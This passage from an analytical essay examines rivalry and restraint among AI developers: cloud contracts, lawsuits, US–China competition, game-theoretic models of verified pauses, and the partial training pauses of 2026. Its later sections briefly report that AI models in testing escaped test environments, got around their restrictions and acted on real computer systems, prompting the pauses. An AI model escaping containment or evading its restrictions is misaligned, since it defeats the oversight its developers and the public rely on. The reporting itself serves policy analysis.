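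Anthropic in turn has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing power. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reported a minimum of $114.5 billion in late October, before Anthropic amended its filing. Anthropic also expects to pay between $125 billion and $150 billion for more computing capacity that uses Google's chips, with delivery from 2028 to 2031. Google will supply part of that capacity.

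In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came from sales through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud partners may put their own needs first, favour other AI companies they have invested in, or learn things about Anthropic that help them compete with it. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the business customers that Anthropic wants.

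In theory, Google's stake in Anthropic should make their race a little safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival with enmity 1 can maintain a safety level of at most 0.3. If Anthropic leads, Google's 13.4% share of its success lowers Google's enmity from 1 to 0.866, which raises that maximum to 0.3/0.866, or about 0.35. Google gets no such benefit when it leads, unless Anthropic owns a similar share of Google.

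This calculation doesn't account for how Anthropic uses Google's investment and chips. They help Anthropic train stronger models and serve more customers, which makes it a more dangerous competitor to all its rivals, including Google.

The contracts also make a long halt expensive. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion. The Google minimum alone averages more than $16 billion a year. Zinner notes that Anthropic can end these agreements only if a supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, although it can cancel some capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Delaying a new model by a few weeks would cost Anthropic little under these contracts, because it could use the capacity to serve existing customers. If it stopped selling its models for a year,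 it would still owe the money. The pressure to avoid a long halt would appear as a sender effect.

Google and Anthropic do not appear to have published an exchange of safety tests like the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, although Anthropic has much closer financial ties to Google than to OpenAI.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Cen and colleagues' data. Ehsan put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% in September 2026.

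Press reports from April 2026, collected by Cen and colleagues, describe Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI as no longer exclusive, though Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. One report called the relationship "visibly fraying at the seams." A month later, when a jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI, Microsoft said it remained committed to their work together, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Microsoft still profits from OpenAI's success while it builds its own models and sells those of other developers.

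Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, and it bought more Anthropic shares in November 2026. Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's services by May 2033. A company that owns part of two rivals gains less when one merely takes business from the other. But Microsoft has no vote in Anthropic if its shares are like Google's and Amazon's. Its cloud business also grows when both developers use more computing power.

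Microsoft and OpenAI once built a safety check into their partnership. In October 2023 OpenAI described a joint board that had to approve either company's release of models above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4. The board could stop a release, so it went further than the later tests between OpenAI and Anthropic. But it governed technology that the two companies shared, and it did not require either to slow down for the other. It is unclear whether the board survived the looser contract of 2026.

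### Musk's companies, OpenAI and Anthropic

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He later accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge, and in 2023 he started a competitor, xAI. His lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours before finding on 18 May that he had sued too late, and that the judge adopted their advisory verdict.

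The verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge thought there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had argued throughout the case that Musk was suing to slow down a competitor, which he denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

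Two other cases also set Musk's companies against OpenAI:

- xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. On 15 June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She had already allowed xAI to amend its complaint once and did not allow it again, as Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* notes. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reported.
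- Musk's side had also sued OpenAI and Apple together. By September 2026 it had settled with Apple and asked the court to drop Apple from the case, and the judge refused to let OpenAI see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).

While these cases went on, Musk reversed his view of Anthropic. In February 2026 he called the company "misanthropic" and evil. On 6 May, in the middle of the OpenAI trial, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quotes a technology analyst who attributed the deal to a common enemy.

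Musk also had an ordinary business reason to rent chips to Anthropic, because idle chips could bring in income shortly before SpaceX listed its shares. Another analyst cited by Axios thought that xAI had built more capacity than users of its Grok models needed, while Anthropic had so many customers that it was limiting their use. Axios doubts that Musk would have rented out the chips if xAI had been as short of computing power as Anthropic.

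Musk gave a third explanation, saying he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Musk's offer to supply computing power to "AI companies that are taking the right steps" and his claim that he has the right to take it back if their AI harms humanity. As Willison points out, Musk would presumably judge this himself, as OpenAI would under its charter.

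The later deals slightly favour the explanation that xAI had spare chips over the explanation that it had a special friendship with Anthropic. By June, Anthropic had also booked space in xAI's larger data centre and Google had bought capacity from xAI, so xAI was selling to two competitors. If OpenAI had asked for the same terms and Musk had refused, that would be good evidence of a pair effect, but no such request is public.

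The contract also gives Musk some power over Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity. But Zinner reports that the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, after which either can leave with 90 days' notice. Musk could then threaten to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power, much as airlines that compete on many of the same routes can punish each other, though he wouldn't necessarily use this threat to promote safety.

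### Meta's less selective rivalry

Meta's best-known hostile moves affected several competitors at once. In the summer of 2025 it hired researchers away from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Shengjia Zhao of OpenAI, who became its chief scientist. That June it also invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake. Scale prepared training data for Meta's rivals OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. This pattern looks like a sender effect, meaning that it reflects Meta's general behavior rather than its relationship with any one rival.

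Meta buys from rivals when it needs to, including Google, which it competes with in both AI and advertising. Cen and colleagues' data include a $10 billion contract for Google's cloud services, in an entry from February 2026.

### Release dates and testing time

Developers have sometimes released models on the same day as a rival or just before a rival's event. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023, and both companies released models on 5 August 2025.

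Same-day releases are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because some would happen by chance. To use invented numbers, suppose two developers each make 12 notable releases a year, on days picked at random from 250 working days. They would share a release day about 0.6 times a year on average (12 × 12/250). Three front-runners form three pairs, so they would average about 1.7 shared days a year. Frequent releases make some overlap inevitable, and companies avoid the same holidays, which makes overlap more likely. A convincing study would compare, for each pair, the actual gaps between the two developers' releases with the gaps expected by chance.

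Even when a developer deliberately times a release to coincide with a rival's, it may move the date by only a few days. Training and testing a major model takes months, so a developer can't build one in response to a launch the week before. It can release a nearly finished model early, in which case it matters most what the developer leaves out to do so.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet its May launch date, and that some staff felt pressured. OpenAI denied cutting corners. This is the closest case to a developer cutting safety tests short to get ahead of a particular rival, since the launch came a day before Google's conference. But the report does not establish that OpenAI chose the date because of the conference.

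In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. It attributed the change to competition with several companies, including Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. If the report is right, the pressure came from the field as a whole, or from OpenAI's own response to it, so the report is not evidence of a feud with one company. We would need to compare other developers' testing times to tell whether OpenAI was unusual.

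Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic held back the first Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had hurt the company commercially. Anthropic was showing restraint toward the field in general, and the delay did not prevent the race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT.

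### The Frontier Model Forum

Some developers also cooperate as a group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop safety practices and share what they learn, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

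All members join on the same terms, so membership alone does not show that OpenAI trusts Anthropic more than Google. In a table of how each developer treats each other one, membership would raise every entry between members by the same amount. It could reveal a difference between members and outsiders such as xAI, which was not among these six companies. But staying out is one decision about the whole group, so it resembles a sender effect more than six separate disputes.

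The Forum's agreement covers sharing information and doesn't limit how fast members develop AI. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff also sets no such limit. It would let AI companies share information, without breaking antitrust law, about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Claims Journal reported in September 2026 that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. Sharing a warning can help a rival avoid an accident and still leave both companies racing. Sharing information could indirectly support restraint if members learned in time that a rival's model was dangerous or that the rival had slowed down.

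### Whether any developer holds back for one rival only

The pairs differ a good deal in how they do business, but much less in anything that could count as restraint:

| Pair | Money and supply | Hostile acts | Safety cooperation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google | OpenAI rents computing power (2025) | Emergency responses to launches (2022, 2025) | Only together with Anthropic (2026) |
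| OpenAI and Anthropic | No direct tie known | Anthropic cuts off access to Claude (2025) | Tests of released models (2025); a further deal abandoned (2026) |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.4% stake and a $121.3 billion minimum (2026) | None known beyond ordinary competition | Only together with OpenAI (2026) |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% stake and $250 billion of services (2025) | None known beyond ordinary competition | Joint release board (2023) |
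| xAI and OpenAI | None known | Three lawsuits, two of them dismissed by June 2026 | None known |
| xAI and Anthropic | Computing contract of up to $120.5 billion (2026) | Musk's public attacks, until early 2026 | None known, though Musk attached a safety condition to the contract |

xAI comes closest to treating two rivals in opposite ways, since it sued OpenAI while it supplied Anthropic. That is a large difference in hostility, but a lawsuit does not make xAI's models less safe, and renting out chips is not a decision to develop them more slowly. No developer in the table is known to have delayed a model for one rival while racing another. That would be hard to do, because all rivals face the same main model.

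The deals for computing power work against restraint. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that the Colossus contract was meant to let Anthropic serve more customers within a month. The income also helps SpaceX pay for its own AI. Cooperating lets both companies go faster, so the number of contracts between them is a poor measure of their restraint.

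Financial ties and safety cooperation are not obviously related either. Microsoft and OpenAI had both, at least in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models though neither owned a stake in the other, while Google and Anthropic have huge contracts but are not known to have tested each other's models. One possible reason is that mutual testing needs researchers with similar methods and worries. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and their departure may have made it easier for the two companies to test each other's models even as it made them rivals. With only six pairs to compare, this is a conjecture.

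Much of the open hostility is directed at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left it because they distrusted its leaders, Musk's side has sued it three times, and Apple filed a trade-secret case against it in July 2026. These complainants are unrelated, which suggests a receiver effect, meaning that OpenAI tends to draw hostility from other companies in general. Its conflict with xAI may therefore be only partly about the relationship between the two. But Musk's grievance is also personal, since he helped to found OpenAI, and successful competitors attract more rivalry, as successful college basketball teams do. Hostility from companies that had no history with OpenAI and were not trying to catch up with it would be better evidence of a receiver effect.

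### Feuds leave more records than cooperation

Musk's lawsuit made public what OpenAI's founders wrote about Google. Executives at other companies may have written similar things about their rivals in emails that no court has released. The history of this pair looks more personal than others partly because it is better documented.

Private cooperation between developers seldom appears in court exhibits. The public learned of the failed testing agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic only after people familiar with the talks described them to a reporter, and other developers may have privately reached or abandoned similar agreements. Companies also choose what to publish about successful cooperation. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over what outside safety evaluators could publish, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which summarises an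 October 2026 Reuters investigation. OpenAI said its cuts were meant to protect confidential information.

Cen and colleagues' data have the opposite bias. Their search terms included "partnership", "investment" and "deal", but no words for conflict or safety, so the search was more likely to find business ties than conflicts or joint safety tests. About 80% of the ties they recorded in a given month each appear in only one document, while the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI appears in 35 documents from April 2026 alone. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were entirely correct and four had sources they could no longer check. The individual entries are therefore fairly reliable, but a missing tie may mean only that nobody wrote about it in English on a page the search could find.

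## American and Chinese developers

Dario Amodei wants frontier companies in democratic countries to slow down together, but he thinks Chinese developers limit how much they can slow. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he argued in his September essay that democracies can slow only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, Amodei expects, those projects would take the lead and run the risks of losing control that American companies are trying to avoid. If the projects escaped disaster, he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily.

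Nationality may therefore matter more than any difference between one American pair and another. If developers raced harder against foreign rivals than against domestic ones, that would produce a pair effect. Gul's view that Chinese companies compete as hard with one another as with foreigners is some evidence that Chinese developers do not.

People use "race with China" for competition between companies, competition between governments, and an argument in American politics against regulating AI. Evidence about one is often of little use in judging the others.

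### Company against company

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Anthropic found DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web.

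Reuters reported in November that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. But this defence does not justify using fraudulent accounts. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

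Distillation shows that some Chinese companies take what they can from American ones, but not that they neglect safety to get ahead. A company that learns from American models may even want its American rivals to go faster. Copying also happens in the other direction. Arbel and Tokson mention reports that Meta set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

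Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese-owned companies is the clearest case of a developer treating rivals differently by nationality. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that in September 2025 the company became the only frontier developer to refuse customers anywhere in the world whose majority owners are from China or other restricted regions. Other developers had only blocked access from those regions. Anthropic loses sales by acting on its concern about China, but the ban limits who can use Claude, not how fast Anthropic trains its next model.

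Nationality would be hard to separate from the other differences between American and Chinese developers. Chinese developers trail the American front-runners, have less computing power and more often publish their models' weights. An American company might treat a French developer in the same position much as it treats a Chinese one.

Some Chinese developers have made safety promises of their own. In May 2024 Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This promise does not depend on what rivals do. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments (人工智能安全承诺) drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence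 Industry Alliance. These cover areas such as safety teams and testing models for weaknesses. Like the American promises, they are voluntary and contain little about how a company would act if a rival were about to overtake it.

### State against state

Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic made the same case in a May 2026 paper, arguing that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's total computing capacity reaches 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation.

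ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the paper's assumption that the next two years will decide the contest. Amodei had already described a similar choice between two futures in January 2025.

On 19 November 2026, a new American rule closed part of the gap in the export controls. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to such data centres entirely. Moonshot would have no choice about such a slowdown, so it would not count as restraint.

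Chip controls could still make American restraint easier by lengthening America's lead, but they also make the offer of cooperation less attractive to China. Amodei's September essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay. The essay proposed both slowing down and keeping China behind, so the rejection is weak evidence that China would refuse a slowdown on equal terms.

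The American government does not always put speed first either. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations). *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Both measures restricted access to finished models but did not stop the companies from training new ones.

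The two governments have begun to cooperate on accidents. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps, announced around a Chinese state visit in September, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but it would not reveal whether either side was secretly training a stronger model.

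Scientists from both countries had earlier proposed "red lines" for AI at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The group included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. One red line was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The statement shows that leading researchers in China and the West share some fears, but it does not bind any company or government.

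### China in American arguments about regulation

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in July 2026 that the United States should not slow down because China would catch up. He made this argument after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He wanted "permissionless innovation", with targeted measures against particular risks. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Both Sacks and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, think a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but Amodei would give up some of the American lead for safety.

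Marcus replies in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap for reasons other than American regulation. The timing supports him. At the start of his term, Trump revoked President Biden's basic reporting requirements for AI companies, so the gap narrowed while federal rules were light. Kimi K3's success is therefore poor evidence that existing rules were holding American companies back, though this does not show that stricter rules would be harmless.

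How much a safety rule would be likely to set back American developers also depends on what the rule requires. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%, against an American advantage in computing power of about ten to one. This is a rough personal estimate, but Sacks's objection is still much stronger against a long pause by one country than against a few weeks of testing.

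Companies have used the same argument to win political support. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Arbel and Tokson quote lobbyists who invoked China to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Wang and the lobbyists may sincerely fear China, but they also had business reasons to say so. Their statements show that the argument is useful in Washington, but not how hard Chinese companies are racing.

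### How far a lead allows a slowdown

Amodei says that the lead over China limits any slowdown, but the slowdown he hopes for is longer than that lead. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, while the estimates of China's lag given earlier range from four to nine months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States develop AI as slowly as it could without losing.

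In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Parrack (2026) argues that measuring the American lead in months misses a larger advantage, because the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a leading Chinese one, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American laboratory could therefore use up its lead, match its rival's research speed with about 29% of its computing power, and devote much of the rest to safety and security. The United States could also run about nine times as many AI workers and defensive systems as China.

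Parrack says this could fail if China pooled its companies' computing power while American companies stayed divided, or if export controls stopped working. His argument also depends on American laboratories protecting their models and methods. If China can steal them, American developers have no secure lead, whether they move fast or slowly.

Slowing American AI development could also slow China's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies would then be learning from less capable American models. In Gan's model of two countries, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts, so a halt can last longer than Amodei's limit suggests. Gan calculates that a leader that only slows down can stay ahead indefinitely while using less than 1% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed.

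Those results depend on how much China learns from American developers. Gan infers this from an assumed lag and catch-up time rather than measuring it. A shrinking lead also leaves less time to react. In the model, some domestic safety rules raise worldwide risk because they slow the leader late in development, which lets a less careful follower catch up when the systems are most powerful.

### Whether the lead is worth racing for

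Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the race has no finish line. Military AI will keep improving, and rivals will copy each advance, so a lead gives only a temporary advantage unless the leading side uses it to conquer or permanently disable the other. They point to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which works through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. They doubt that an economic lead would last either, since many customers switch easily between models.

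They accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those technologies depend on factories and manufacturing skill that is hard to acquire, while ideas in AI spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. But the best AI models also need very many advanced chips, so part of the American lead is of a kind that can last.

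Recursive self-improvement is the most serious challenge to Arbel and Tokson's argument. If AI can build better AI, a lead of a few months might grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. But they wrote in May, and by September Amodei believed that AI's role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster since the summer. Faster progress makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that one country's lead will keep growing, though it does not prove this will happen, since rivals can use AI for research too.

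Bauschard questions whether a better AI model would lead to military domination. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers, and China could lead in some of these while the United States led in models. He adds that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes that a Chinese AI would reliably obey the Chinese state.

Arbel and Tokson have not shown that there is no race, because a race, as defined at the start, needs no finish line. Their better point is that the prize is smaller and shorter-lived than American officials claim. In most of the formal models, such a prize would make it rational to take fewer risks.

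Belief in a race can also help create one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. An American rush could change that. If they are right about China's intentions, the United States has more to gain from reassuring China than Sacks's argument implies.

### What a verified agreement would need

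In early December Amodei said he would support a pause if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. Gan's model shows how good the verification would have to be. Two countries agree to pause, and each can secretly continue. The table gives one country's payoff in his example, before the cost of monitoring:

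| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *q*. The other country then resumes development, and the cheat gets 1.0. If nobody catches it in time, it gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*),

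which requires a *q* of at least 32%.

Inspectors have a response window of *w* months in which to discover a secret programme. If they would discover it at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding it in that time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). For a 32% chance of discovery in a 12-month window, *m* has to be at least 0.032. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27*m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of discovery. The follower's catch-up time has shrunk to 6.9 months by month 18.9 of the pause, so the agreement described earlier fails then.

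The threat to resume also has to be believable. In the example, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by waiting, so it would resume. If it preferred to stay paused because it thought a race was too dangerous, its rival could cheat without fear of a response.

A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable, but it would not reassure a government that fears its rival may cheat anyway, because an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, at more than three times the price either country would accept. Gan says that some of the values behind these payoffs are not based on evidence, so the figures illustrate the problem and do not predict how long a real agreement would last.

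The benefit of a pause depends heavily on what happens afterwards. In Gan's calibration, two countries racing at full speed face an 80% probability of catastrophe. A joint 24-month pause lowers it to 7% if the danger from the second country's programme ends once the first country finishes developing top-level AI. If the second country continues to the same level with its weaker safety research, the probability is still 79%. An agreement that also commits the second country to the first's safety research would help reduce this danger and extend the period in which cooperation is possible from 18.9 months to 25.5.

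Gan treats each country as a single decision-maker, but a real agreement would have to bind every developer in both. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for an American–Chinese pause, would have inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and would allow training only in audited facilities. These checks could catch a company that broke the pause without its government's knowledge, or a government that broke it on purpose.

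## The slowdowns of 2026 as a test

Between August and December 2026, American developers slowed some of their work without a verified agreement of the kind Gan models. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI models being tested got around their restrictions and acted on real computer systems. Several companies faced the same alarm that autumn while their old quarrels continued, so their behaviour gives some evidence of what restraint depends on.

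### The pauses of August

OpenAI announced the first slowdown on 7 August. It could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, and stop internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI launched the model within five weeks, so the slowdown was short.

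On 18 August OpenAI went further, pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause covered only some training and lasted two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two main reasons, both concerning its own models: the Hugging Face breach and the test results for Astra.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training of unreleased models, for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. It had also been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic's pause was also partial. It froze the set-up of some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and stopped non-essential training,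 according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

Some people in the industry credited the employees' July statement, which both companies had endorsed within hours, for the pauses. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a possible success for the statement but hoped that next time developers would act before losing control of anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. Adler wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, and he thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

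### Nine hours on 12 September

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. That day he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

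Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time the next day. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all expressed support within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour after the essay appeared, Musk quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." He had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause but had stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that developers needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

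Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had argued the other side (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that would be slowing down.

Nobody paused anything that day, and endorsing the speed limits in Amodei's plan committed nobody to a date or an amount. Those limits depended on other companies and on governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman did promise to match the one part Anthropic had promised unconditionally, access for outside evaluators, and saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption.

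The endorsements had some financial cost, since AI shares fell the following week. In a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin writes that the market gives companies a strong reason to keep going even if they sincerely want to slow down.

### A second pause and a White House agreement

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after another escape from a test environment. It resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This pause was shorter than the first but broader, also covering internal use of the newest models with tools. Qianlong reports that OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened, planned a new one with more safety training, and did not rule out further pauses. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as normal.

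During that pause, on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

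The Accord is voluntary and does not limit speed, so Gan concluded that it would not slow the race. Nvidia signed it less than three weeks after Huang had spoken against slowing down, which suggests that a company can sign without accepting any slowdown.

### New models, then a delay

The public race continued. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. Fable 5.2 raised the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by five points, about two months after GPT-6 Astra set the previous record. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a five-point rise would take more than four months.

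Endorsing a slower pace did not stop the two front-runners from releasing stronger models a few days apart. These releases do not show that the September promises were empty, because the companies had probably done much of the work before Amodei wrote, and neither had promised to withhold finished models.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage StanislavKrym quotes.

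The delay did not depend on rivals. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic might extend it if the company's own safety and security work had not progressed enough by January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety projects. Amodei also halted the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic had better filters against misuse, though existing products stayed on sale.

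He added an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He proposed that the law require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Date | Developer | Step | Depended on rivals? | Answer in kind | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Slows work on Astra | No | None known | At most five weeks |
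| 18 August | OpenAI | Pauses some training | No | Anthropic discloses its own pause two weeks later | Two weeks of some training; resources moved to safety |
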